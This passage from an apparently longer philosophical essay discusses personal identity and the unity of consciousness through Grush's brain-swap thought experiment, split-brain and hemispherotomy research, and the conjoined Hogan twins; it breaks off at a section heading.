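Swapping one neuron for another of the same kind was the step in Zuboff's story that people took least seriously. Grush's Theseus undergoes such swaps on a large scale while every causal link keeps working. Two cloned brains run two matching bodies, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. Engineers divide each brain into five parts, including the left hemisphere and the cerebellum, and join them by remote links. They then repeatedly swap corresponding parts between the two brains, too quickly to interrupt any signal. Each body always has one part of each kind, and both behave as if nothing had happened.

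For a pure functionalist there are two subjects, one for each body, and the exchanges don't matter. Someone who ties a mind to its own brain has to say what happens to the original man on Earth when two of his five parts are helping to run the other body. Grush describes these possibilities:

- **He survives**, spread over two systems, though his parts no longer act together as one brain. Anyone who answered Zuboff by requiring causal connection can't say this.
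- **He ceases to exist, and nobody replaces him.** His body then talks and behaves normally without having any experiences.
- **He ceases to exist, and someone else replaces him.** Every combination of parts has its own mind.
- **He survives to a degree.** The man on Earth is now 60 per cent the original and 40 per cent his clone.

The third possibility implies many minds. Each of the five places in a brain can hold a part from either original, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible complete brains. Whatever parts one body has, the other has the rest, so the 32 brains form 16 pairs. If the exchanges are random, a given original brain is whole one time in 16, or 6.25 per cent of the time, so Grush's figure of about 6 per cent is right. But he counts 16 minds, existing one at a time, and there should be 32, existing two at a time. An original brain is whole and controlling its own body only one time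 in 32.

Each of these minds would believe it had lived continuously. Suppose the phone rings while the original man doesn't exist, and his body answers it. When his parts come back together, he will remember the call, because the part that stores new memories was working in one brain or the other throughout. This is a quasi-memory, since someone else took the call. By Grush's calculation, about 94 per cent of what he remembers from the time since the exchanges began is quasi-memory.

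If the man doesn't come back even when his parts do, every exchange permanently ends two lives. Grush thinks there is reason to doubt this. Before some brain operations, doctors anesthetize one hemisphere and let it wake again, and everyone agrees that the patient still exists afterwards.

Requiring a brain's parts to really act on one another doesn't settle which mind is present. Every combination of parts is a complete brain that meets this requirement, so there is as much reason to think that someone is there after an exchange as before it. Psychological continuity doesn't pick out a single person either. After an exchange, each brain inherits memories from both of the earlier ones, so each mental life divides and combines with the other at once. If the man on Earth remembers peeling an apple last week, some of the parts that store the memory may have got it from an apple on Twin Earth.

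## Split-brain patients

In Zuboff's story, a drunken watchman accidentally splits a brain in two. Surgeons do something similar to treat severe epilepsy. The two hemispheres exchange most of their signals through the corpus callosum, a band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, and a seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread along it to the other. If surgeons cut the band, the patient may stay conscious during a seizure, or at least not collapse.

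People predicted what cutting the corpus callosum would do to the mind long before anyone tried it. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018), Schechter recounts that Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, predicted in 1860 that it would turn one self into two, just as cutting a worm makes two worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected the opposite. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, to show that his consciousness would stay whole, but Sherrington never did.

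The first patients seemed to prove McDougall right. Around 1940 the surgeon William van Wagenen cut the corpus callosum in 28 people, by one later count. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined them and found almost nothing wrong. But van Wagenen had probably left some fibres intact, and Akelaitis used ordinary tests for brain damage, which let patients look at and handle things freely.

### A word for one hemisphere

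Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body and visual field. Your right hemisphere receives what either eye sees to the left of the point you are looking at. It also receives touch from the left hand and controls that hand's fingers. The left hemisphere does the same for the right side, and in most people it also controls speech. You don't normally notice this division, because the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres within a few hundredths of a second.

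In 1962 Philip Vogel, working with Joseph Bogen, operated on a man named Bill Jenkins. Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested Jenkins and later patients by flashing words and pictures to one side of the point they were looking at, too briefly for their eyes to move. Patients could name whatever appeared on the right. When something appeared on the left, they usually said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object.

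De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a famous later trial with a patient known as Joe. He looked at the centre of a screen while the word "Texas" appeared on the left, so only his right hemisphere received it. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but had no idea why. He wasn't copying, since nobody had shown him a hat. Some process in his brain had read the word, found something that goes with Texas and planned a drawing, but he couldn't tell anyone about it.

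In another experiment, Joe learned to play a guessing game with himself. The experimenters flashed a digit on the left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. The game seems to have two players, but De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the answer and had trouble saying it, and that the pointing may have helped him find the word. It's hard to see, though, why someone who knows the answer is 7 would say 4 first.

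### When the hands disagree

Akelaitis did notice "an apparent conflict between the desired act and the actually performed act". A patient might choose a piece of clothing with one hand while the other hand reached for something else. People call this alien hand, anarchic hand or intermanual conflict.

No one has observed patients' daily lives in enough detail to give a firm rate for how often this happens. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* calls it occasional, but Bogen reported some conflict in most of his patients soon after surgery. These accounts may differ because researchers looked at different times after surgery. De Haan and colleagues place such incidents mainly in the early period after the operation. The incidents usually fade within weeks or months, although a few patients have had them for years.

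Other kinds of damage to the corpus callosum can also cause conflict between the hands. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a child who lost most of the corpus callosum after a bleed. In scans 20 months later, only the connections between matching areas at the top of the two frontal lobes were clearly weaker than in other children. Those areas help to plan movements, so the conflict may come from losing the signals that normally stop one hand from acting on a plan the other has dropped.

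The patients describe the hand as a nuisance and do not feel that there is another person inside them. This is weaker evidence against a second subject than it seems, because the descriptions come from the speaking hemisphere. A second subject in the right hemisphere would have no way of saying that the other hand was the nuisance. In Raid's terms, the patient's body works roughly like an OR gate, since either hemisphere can start a movement, but each controls only one hand well.

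### One perceiver with a divided view

For decades textbooks said that a split-brain patient could respond to things seen on the left only with the left hand, and to things seen on the right only with the right hand or in words. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this in five experiments with two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans showed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients saw pictures or shapes on one side or the other and reported where these were, which way they were turned or what they showed, using the left hand, the right hand or speech.

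The patients could report whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field and roughly where, and their accuracy on its orientation and identity was well above chance. Their results were about the same however they answered, but the side on which a picture appeared did matter. One patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, again however the patient answered. Neither patient could reliably compare two things on opposite sides of the visual field.

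People can sometimes guess correctly about things they aren't aware of seeing, so the researchers also asked the patients how confident they were. When confidence was high, the type of response still made no difference. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the cut divides perception but leaves one conscious agent, who sees the whole field and controls the whole body. The patients said they still felt like one person, according to Discover magazine. De Haan and colleagues compare the idea to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync, so that one viewer gets two streams of information that don't fit together.

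The old report "I saw nothing" was clearly misleading. Every patient tested this way can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, so some earlier patients may have meant that they saw something but couldn't say what it was. The tested patients can also tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other look like a single moving dot.

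### Cues through the body

Gazzaniga's group had another explanation, which Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) set out in *Unifying control over the body*. The two hemispheres of a split brain can still share information by cross-cueing, in which one produces a movement or sensation that the other can detect. A tiny eye movement to the left, for example, could be enough to indicate that something had appeared there.

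Experimenters flashed digits from 2 to 9 to the left of a split-brain patient called LB. He named them correctly, but the delay before he answered grew in proportion to the digit. LB admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". His right hemisphere had received the digit and evidently reacted when the count reached it. Three yes-or-no signals are enough to pick out one of eight digits, so a cue that carries very little information can support an answer that looks like full awareness, as long as the patient knows the options. With an open list, such as any object in the house, the method would take far too long.

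One of Pinto's results fits the idea that only a little information passes between the hemispheres. Volz and colleagues say that when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere, the patient could report where a picture was but not what it was, and position takes much less information to convey than identity. Pinto's group reports above-chance identification for all kinds of response, so the two sides disagree even about what the data show.

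The hemispheres may also need no cue for some tasks, since either one can move either arm well enough for simple pointing. This can make them appear to share a thought. When a patient called JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when experimenters showed him "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire with a dog on top of it, not a sausage in a bun. The two hemispheres had apparently taken turns controlling one hand.

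Pinto's group objected that cueing takes time, while the patient had been equally quick with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that the patient had had many years to practise. Pinto's group hadn't published reaction times for the spoken answers, which pointing can't explain, and longer ones would have been good evidence of cueing. In a follow-up, *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) found that DDC was bad at matching things across the two sides but felt confident, and could combine the sides by deliberately working one step at a time. They take this as a sign that conscious thought is still unified, but cueing would also require a slow, step-by-step method.

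Volz and colleagues also have positive evidence for two streams. In one experiment, patients searched a display for a target about twice as fast when the display was split between the two sides as when it was all on one side. People with intact brains gained nothing from the split. In another, patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that patients can also draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, while other people's two drawings start to resemble each other. None of this proves that both processes are conscious, since a healthy brain does many things at once without awareness. Reading a word and working out what goes with it is harder to dismiss as unconscious.

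### A centimetre of fibres

Split-brain operations are now rare, and few of the original patients are still alive, but researchers have recently begun to test a new group of adults. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports scans of their brains at rest. In patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less closely matched than in other people. In patients who kept some fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, even as little as a centimetre, the activity matched as closely as usual.

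Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT, who had a centimetre of corpus callosum left, with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the spot either on the same hand or on the matching finger of the other hand. In another, patients had to name objects held in their left hand.

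| Patient | Months since surgery | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (a centimetre left) | 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| TJ | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| NR | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |

TJ had only one try at naming because she insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could locate every touch on that hand when she answered with it. She failed to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said there was something wrong with her eyes, then did the task quickly with her left hand. Gazzaniga calls the source of such explanations the left-hemisphere interpreter. Patients seem to produce a plausible reason for whatever they find themselves doing, which is another reason to be careful with their reports of feeling like one person.

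Bekir and colleagues say these results support the classic picture over Pinto's. They do for TJ, but the numbers for the other patients are small. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which counts as a failure only because five trials are too few to rule out luck when chance is set at one in five. The time since surgery also differs. Jarrett (2017) notes in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks* that Pinto's patients had lived with the cut for many years, so the divided mind might be real but temporary. Both research teams could be right about their own patients.

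BT's case is a better guide to what the fibres do. The researchers expected the remaining piece, which connects visual areas, to carry only vision, but it also carried touch and speech. All four patients still had their deeper connections, so those can't explain why BT differed from the others. Other patients with a similar remnant had some deficits when doctors tested them within six months, whereas BT's brain had six years to adapt.

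Fernandez (2025) says in a university news report, *New findings in split-brain science*, that such minimal connections "can unify consciousness". The experiments measured whether information crosses between the hemispheres, which isn't quite the same thing. Integrated information theory connects the two. It predicts that if surgeons cut the fibres one at a time, one consciousness would suddenly become two at some point. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told a symposium of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that these patients provide evidence for this. The results are at least consistent with the prediction, but one patient with a centimetre of fibres left and several with none can't show whether the change is sudden, and the earlier patients with partial deficits suggest that it may be gradual.

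### How many minds

Philosophers have drawn very different conclusions from these patients. Roland Puccetti held that they have two streams of consciousness, and that everyone else does too. Adults have survived the loss of either hemisphere, so he reasoned that each can support a mind. An operation that only removes connections can't create a mind, so there must have been two before the surgery. The British doctor Arthur Wigan had argued much the same in 1844. Puccetti's last step is weak because, as with Grush's paperweights, being divisible in two doesn't make a thing two already. While the corpus callosum works, neither hemisphere runs independently of the other, so in Bostrom's terms they aren't yet insulated from each other. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) proposes a milder version, in which everyone has two streams laid over each other that only seem to be one.

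Schechter also counts two minds in split-brain patients, but one person. Thoughts within a hemisphere affect one another directly, while thoughts in different hemispheres interact mostly through the body, as two people's thoughts do. Yet neither thinker recognises the other, and when either thinks "I", the word refers to the whole human being. On her view, a person must be able to distinguish himself from others and deal with them as others, and only the whole patient can do that. Dennett's silent passenger differs because he soon knows that someone else controls his body.

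This explains why friends and family easily treat the patient as one person. It also implies, awkwardly, that if a patient's right hemisphere gradually acquired enough language and self-knowledge to think "I am not the one who is talking", one person would become two with no change in the wiring. However many persons there are, if there are two minds, each may be able to suffer.

In *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971), Thomas Nagel suggested that no whole number of minds is right for split-brain patients. He argued that the right hemisphere isn't a mere machine, because the left hand, which it controls, does things too intelligent to be automatic. He argued against two minds because the patients are so well coordinated in everyday life, yet he thought their behavior in the laboratory was too divided for one. He also rejected the idea that they have one mind at home and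 two in the laboratory, because the experiment doesn't change the brain's anatomy. Nagel suggested that our idea of a single subject may not fit even ordinary people as neatly as we think.

Nagel's argument depends on the claim that two minds couldn't coordinate so well. If cueing and shared senses can explain the coordination, then it is reasonable to say that the patient has two minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's gradual series is a stronger defence of Nagel's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on how well coordinated anyone's behaviour is.

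Tim Bayne argued in 2008 that a split-brain patient has only one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. At any moment the patient is conscious through one hemisphere, usually the one that the task calls on. He could point to experiments with composite faces, made from the left half of one face and the right half of another. Patients usually respond to one half and notice nothing odd. They match the face by its left half and name it by its right half, and rarely do both at once.

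Experiments in which patients do two things at once are the main difficulty for the view that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. If a patient really draws a circle with one hand while drawing a square with the other, either one of the drawings is made unconsciously or the stream switches very fast. It is also unclear why this would count as a single stream, because the moments before and after a switch may not be felt together if the first hemisphere can't pass its contents to the second.

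Michael Lockwood defended partial unity in *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989). On this view, a patient might see a key on the left and a ring on the right while in a cheerful mood that depends on structures both hemispheres share. The mood would be co-conscious with the sight of the key and with the sight of the ring, but the two sights would not be co-conscious with each other. Identity can't work this way because it is transitive, but the definition of co-consciousness doesn't require transitivity.

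Emotion provides some support for partial unity. When Sperry flashed a nude picture among dull ones to a patient's right hemisphere, she said she had seen nothing, but she blushed and giggled and couldn't explain why. Both sides seemed to share the amusement. But the left hemisphere could have become amused separately, after she felt her face go warm and heard herself giggle, just as two people who laugh at the same joke are each amused. Establishing partial unity would require showing that both sides share one mood rather than having two matching moods, and no experiment so far can distinguish these. The objection that nobody can imagine being such a subject has the same answer here as it had for fractional counts.

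The simultaneous tasks make switching look like the least likely of these accounts. The choice between two streams and partial unity depends on whether the deep connections carry experiences across or only cause similar ones on each side. De Haan and colleagues, who include Schechter, Bayne and people from both Pinto's and Gazzaniga's groups, agree that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether there is one conscious agent or two.

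One proposed test would ask a split-brain patient to choose freely among four options and imagine an activity that stands for the chosen one. Researchers would then use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree by luck a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row about once in a million. The test isn't perfect, since two hemispheres with the same past might have the same favourites, but frequent disagreement would be hard to reconcile with a single agent.

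### One body for both halves

Anyone who believes that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness has to explain why this disrupts their lives so little. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), who think that there are two, report that the patients hold conversations, keep their friends and in many cases have jobs.

Part of the answer is that outside the laboratory the two hemispheres receive nearly the same information. The eyes move together, so a glance round a room shows both hemispheres everything in it within a second or two. Each ear sends signals to both hemispheres, so both receive the sound of the patient's own speech. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* notes that patients turn their heads or talk aloud in ways that spread information. The classic experiments work only because the picture disappears before any of this can happen.

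The hemispheres also share a brainstem, which controls waking and sleep, and a blood supply, which carries the same hormones to both. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that in sleeping patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, the slow electrical waves of deep sleep seldom crossed between the hemispheres. But the patients never slept with only one hemisphere, the way dolphins can. If the right hemisphere is always awake, tired or frightened at the same time as the left, it has less reason to want something different.

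Raid's two brains stay in step for a similar reason, although a patient's hemispheres, unlike her brains, have different skills and, for an instant, different views. The hemispheres stay coordinated mostly because each quickly finds out what the other has done. If the left hand picks up a cup, both hemispheres soon see it, and the easiest thing to do next is to drink. They also share one past and have the same habits, plans and friends.

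Matching activity in the two hemispheres might mean that they are exchanging signals, or only that they are receiving the same input. Researchers who described their work to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society therefore scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched a film, to find out how much matching the film alone would produce.

Adrian Downey argues that the body does more than keep two streams together. He thinks that as patients learn to use cues, the loop through muscles, senses and surroundings becomes part of what makes their experience one, as the corpus callosum was before. The delay in LB's counting is a difficulty for this view. He needed extra time for each digit, and during that time there seems to have been a digit on one side that he could not yet report. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's question about Aleph and its robots also applies to LB, who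 may have been learning about his own mind or hearing from another. The question may have no better answer here.

### A hemisphere with no body

Split-brain surgery leaves both hemispheres attached to the body. Surgeons perform another operation, hemispherotomy, mostly on children whose seizures come from one badly damaged hemisphere. They disconnect much or all of that hemisphere's cortex, its outer layer, from the other hemisphere and from everything below it, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child recovers with the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex is alive but can't see, hear, move the body or report anything, though in some patients the nerve pathway from the nose still reaches it.

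After a hemispherotomy, nobody can ask the isolated hemisphere about any experiences it might have. Some researchers speak of a possible "island of awareness", a mind with no contact with the world. Early scans gave conflicting results. In 2020 Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found that the isolated side kept its usual networks of connected activity, with a pattern like that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more children also found the networks intact, including one that is active in daydreaming. The researchers took this as a sign that the isolated side might be aware, but such networks can persist in coma and under anaesthetic.

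Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, instead used scalp electrodes to compare brain activity in ten awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of a hemisphere in the other three.

The main measure is the spectral exponent, which describes how fast the power of the brain's electrical activity falls from slow waves to fast ones. If the power at a frequency *f* is proportional to *f* raised to the exponent, an exponent of −2 means that waves at 10 cycles per second have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second, and −3 means a thousandth. More negative exponents occur in deep sleep, anaesthesia and the vegetative state. The measure also separates these states from those in which people are conscious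 but cut off from their surroundings, such as dreaming under ketamine.

After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex fell in all ten children. Compared with 44 healthy children, it was now in the range of deep sleep, while the other hemisphere's exponent stayed in the waking range. The isolated cortex's activity still differed from normal sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it lacked spindles, short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

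The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other one, but it stayed awake. So the slow waves probably come from losing signals from the brainstem and thalamus rather than from losing the corpus callosum. This fits the split-brain patients, whose hemispheres keep those signals and are both clearly awake.

Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. People woken from the deepest sleep report no experience about 70 per cent of the time, which leaves many cases in which they were experiencing something. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. In the children who had the surgery, the cortex was already abnormal beforehand, and its exponent was already slightly low.

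Even if the isolated cortex is unconscious, that wouldn't show that a mind needs a body. Dennett's narrator loses every link to his body but keeps a whole brain, including the brainstem that would wake him up. The children's isolated cortex is cut off from the brainstem too. The findings count against the idea that a large piece of living human cortex is enough for a mind by itself, and they give some support to Cosmelli and Thompson, who held that the systems that regulate a brain can't simply be left out. The findings can't show whether those systems have to include anything outside the skull.

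Better tests are possible. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and recording how complex its response is. This method can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. Where the pathway from the nose is intact, researchers could also test whether the cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells.

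## Twins whose brains are joined

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Vancouver in October 2006, are craniopagus twins, meaning that they are joined at the head, and their brains are connected. According to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, they have one continuous skull containing four cerebral hemispheres. Each has her own body below the neck.

*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011), a New York Times Magazine article, is the most detailed account of Krista and Tatiana's early life. Scans show a thin line of tissue running from one twin's brain to the other's. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called it a thalamic bridge because he believes it links Krista's thalamus to Tatiana's. Signals from every sense except smell pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, so a link there could let one twin's sensations reach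 the other. Other neuroscientists, who had seen one image out of hundreds, were reluctant to confirm the exact anatomy, though many thought the brains were probably connected. Each twin also has an unusually short corpus callosum and one undersized hemisphere, the left in Tatiana and the right in Krista. Surgeons would have had to split the thalami to separate the twins, which might have killed them, and the family decided against it.

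Detailed reporting on the twins seems to stop when they were about eleven. Wikipedia's *Krista and Tatiana Hogan* gives their age as 19 and says they live with their mother in Vernon, British Columbia, but some of its statements have no source. There seems to be no recent, reliable account of their lives or their views on the questions philosophers ask about them. Now that they are adults, they can decide whether to be studied.

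### Tests, films and family stories

Clinicians have tested the link only a few times. When the twins were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, which processes images. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. He didn't publish the results. Scalp electrodes locate activity poorly, especially with two brains in one skull, and some of the signal on Krista's scalp may have spread from Tatiana's brain.

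At a check-up when they were four, their neurologist gave Tatiana a toy turkey where Krista couldn't see it and asked Krista what it was. Krista paused and said, "Robin?" The neurologist thought this was extraordinary, but it was a single trial. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested to Dominus that Krista might have felt her sister make small movements and associated them with a robin they had once liked. Gazzaniga's group explains some split-brain results in the same way, and twins who share a skull have many chances to pick up such cues.

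Doctors have also scanned the twins' brains to see which limbs each brain handles. According to a 2014 television documentary by Judith Pyke, Tatiana's brain processes signals from three of her own limbs and from Krista's right arm. Krista's brain processes signals from three of her own limbs and from Tatiana's left leg. The philosopher Tom Cochrane (not the neurosurgeon) points out in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) that the film doesn't specify whether these signals are sensations, commands or both. The documentaries suggest that each twin can move all four of her own limbs and the one limb of her sister's that her brain processes signals from. If so, both can move Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg.

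The films also show the twins, with their eyes covered, saying where someone is touching the other's body. When the neurologist touched Tatiana's left foot, Krista named the place and said, "I can feel that." This fits the scans, since signals from that leg reportedly go to Krista's brain, but it is weaker evidence about touch elsewhere on Tatiana's body. Dominus, who spent five days with the family, tickled Tatiana's foot out of Krista's sight, and Krista said, "Now do me." Dominus also heard one twin name a toy that only the other could see, though at other times the link seemed to fail. The family says the twins have to "tune in" and that the effort tires them.

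Much of the rest is known only from the family. Their mother says that Tatiana can see out of both of Krista's eyes and Krista out of one of Tatiana's. The family also says that the twins share taste sensations, but the accounts conflict. Dominus writes that Krista likes ketchup and that Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. Cochrane, who relies on the documentaries, says that Tatiana likes it and Krista tries to stop her eating it.

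Accounts of a headache in Pyke's second documentary, from 2017, also conflict. Cochrane thinks Krista is the one who says her sister has a headache. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a later paper in the same journal, attributes that remark to Tatiana. Since philosophers disagree about which twin is speaking, the clip can't settle who felt what first.

In the same film the twins say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same time. Ten yes-or-no signals would be enough to identify the number, so they could in theory agree on it through tiny movements. But if they succeeded quickly and repeatedly, movements would be a poor explanation.

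Nobody has published a controlled study of any of this. When the twins were four, their step-grandfather said that doctors could do whatever the girls' health required, but that nobody was going to "poke and prod and experiment on them". Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) notes that special abilities parents report in their children often vanish in formal tests. I think some touch and pain probably cross between the twins, since there is a plausible route and several people outside the family have seen signs of it. The evidence for shared sight is weaker, and there is almost none for shared thoughts.

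### One experience or two

Suppose someone strokes Krista's cheek and both twins feel it. They may both have one and the same experience, or each may have her own experience, similar to the other's and with the same cause. Cochrane calls the first possibility sharing and the second divergence.

One stimulus could give each twin her own experience in two ways. The signal might split before either twin feels anything. The neurosurgeon explains the strobe test this way, saying that the signal from Tatiana's eyes splits at her thalamus and each twin's visual cortex then produces its own image. Alternatively, Krista might feel the stroke first, and her experience might cause a copy in Tatiana.

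The twins' reports can't show whether they share one experience of the stroke or have two, because the twins could describe it in the same words either way. Different reports wouldn't rule out a shared experience either, since one twin might enjoy a sensation that the other dislikes. In principle, scientists could try to change how the stroke feels to only one twin. If they succeeded, there must have been two experiences. But nobody can adjust a brain that finely, and the attempt would be far too invasive.

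Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general:

1. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where a finished experience comes together. Damaging or stimulating a particular area removes or produces a particular aspect of experience.
2. So each aspect of an experience is located where the brain processes it, and later stages don't make fresh copies.
3. Much of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it.
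4. If Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she must be drawing on processing in Krista's brain.
5. So the same processing underlies both twins' pain, and to that extent they have one pain between them.

Later stages, such as working out exactly where it hurts, may be separate for each twin.

The most obvious objection is to the second step. On many theories, processing becomes conscious only by interacting with much of the rest of the brain, including the areas for attention and working memory. The twins have separate cortices, so what they share may be an unconscious stage that leads to two conscious pains. Cochrane replies that what makes a pain conscious is a separate question from where the pain is. He argues that the rest of the brain may be needed to make the pain conscious, but doesn't hold a second copy of how it feels. He concedes that if consciousness is just the integration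 of information across a whole brain, the twins can't share any of it.

I don't think the reply is enough. In Grush's example, an alarm clock rings once and wakes two sleepers, so there are two awakenings even though the ring isn't copied. If becoming conscious of a pain requires an interaction with the rest of a brain, two such interactions could be two pains that involve the same cells.

Pain is also a less clear example than Cochrane needs. When Tatiana fell while sledging, Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt. Cochrane can say that the unpleasantness arises in areas the twins don't share, but then the hurt, which is mainly what most of us mean by pain, was Tatiana's alone.

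### Could Krista mistake Tatiana's experience for her own?

Langland-Hassan's *Introspective Misidentification* uses the twins to argue that you can be right that there is a pain and wrong only about whose it is. This seems impossible, even though you might mistake an itch for a pain. Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask someone who complains of a headache, "are you sure it is you who have pains?"

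Suppose Krista's eyes are covered while Tatiana looks at a toy pony. If Krista's brain produces its own copy of the image, she is aware of her own experience and can't be wrong about whose it is. But there may be only one experience, in Tatiana's visual cortex, and the processes in Krista's brain that normally keep track of her own experiences might also track this one across the bridge. If she were distracted and thought "I seem to see a pony", she would be right about the experience and wrong only about whose it was. Langland-Hassan doesn't claim that this happens, and there are no reports of either twin making such a mistake.

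His opponents can say that if Krista is aware of an experience from the inside, it is hers too, so there is no mistake. Langland-Hassan calls this principle Midas Touch, because introspection would make whatever it touched part of oneself. He points out that we all have mental states we can't introspect, such as hidden biases, which are ours because they occur in our brains and interact with the rest of our minds. If that is enough to make a state ours, we need a special reason to think that introspection would be enough by itself. He accepts that a belief or intention bound up with the rest of Krista's thinking would be hers wherever it occurred, but he doesn't think the same must be true of perceptions.

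This is a good reply about biases, which can exist without feeling like anything. But if Krista feels a pain, it is hard to see what more it would take for her to be in pain. The twins seem to think of it this way too. Tatiana answered "Both of us" when an interviewer asked which of them got the headache.

Even if Tatiana and Krista share a single headache, they don't know each other's minds in the way they know their own. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* argues that Tatiana needs only to feel the headache to know that she is in pain, but to know that Krista is in pain, she must also believe that their pains normally go together. If she learned that the link had failed, she would have less reason to think that Krista's head hurt, but just as much reason to think that she was in pain herself.

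### Overlapping minds

Philosophers have generally assumed that an experience can belong to only one subject. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, defends a weaker rule, that two subjects can have the same experience only if they overlap, either by sharing a part or by one being part of the other. A scratch on a car's roof is also a scratch on the car, but there is only one scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver, both break down alcohol, but there is only one process. Likewise, if the bridge and the tissue around it are part of both Hogan minds, a sensation there could belong to both twins, and they would still be two subjects.

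Roelofs also considers minds with no part in common. If radio implants made some of your experiences co-conscious with a stranger's, he thinks the two of you together would have to be a further subject, because someone must have the combined experience. The twins don't need a third subject if each feels the shared stroke together with what she herself sees, but the two views are never experienced together. Lockwood described split-brain patients in much the same way, except that each patient's overlapping experiences belong to one person.

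The most serious objection is that experiences affect one another. The same food tastes different to someone who is cheerful and someone who is miserable. If a sensation belonged to both twins, it would be surrounded by Krista's other experiences and by Tatiana's, so it would have to feel two ways at once. Cochrane and Roelofs give different answers:

- Cochrane compares the sensation to a note in a chord. D sounds different with F sharp than with F natural, but it contributes the same thing to both chords.
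- Roelofs says that how an experience feels depends on which experiences it is joined to, whoever has them. The sensation would feel the same to both twins, and both would feel the influence of everything joined to it, including experiences that only the other one has.

Dominus saw an incident in a hotel restaurant that tests both answers. Krista bit into a chicken finger, and Tatiana made a face and said, "It's too yucky." Krista insisted that it was yummy. It was late, and both were tired. If the twins shared one taste, then their pleasure and disgust were either reactions that didn't change the taste, as Cochrane would say, or part of what made it taste as it did. On Roelofs's view, if the reactions changed the taste, both twins would have tasted the same mixture of yummy and yucky, which neither reported. It seems simpler to say that the twins reacted differently to one taste or that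 there were two tastes.

### Two people who know who they are

The twins are two people on all of these accounts. One can sleep while the other is awake, and they have different tastes and temperaments. When they were four and their mother was dressing them for a trip, Krista told her, "I am just me," and Tatiana then said the same about herself.

A few signs suggest that the twins have a single consciousness. Krista once said that she had two pieces of paper when each twin had one, and Tatiana agreed. Cochrane admits that a determined sceptic could argue that they have one consciousness with two personalities, as some people think is the case in dissociative identity disorder. He finds this far-fetched, and thinks the best evidence against it is that each twin can do things that the other can't, such as moving her own outer arm.

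So shared senses alone don't make two people one. The twins may share touch, pain, some sight and control of two limbs, yet each seems sure which twin she is. Raid's two brains can't tell themselves apart because they share everything, whereas each twin has her own eyes, cortex, memories and plans. The kind of connection may also matter. A centimetre of corpus callosum, which joins cortex to cortex, was enough for BT's two hemispheres to work together normally. The twins' bridge joins two relay stations, each with a whole brain above it.

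### When they want different things

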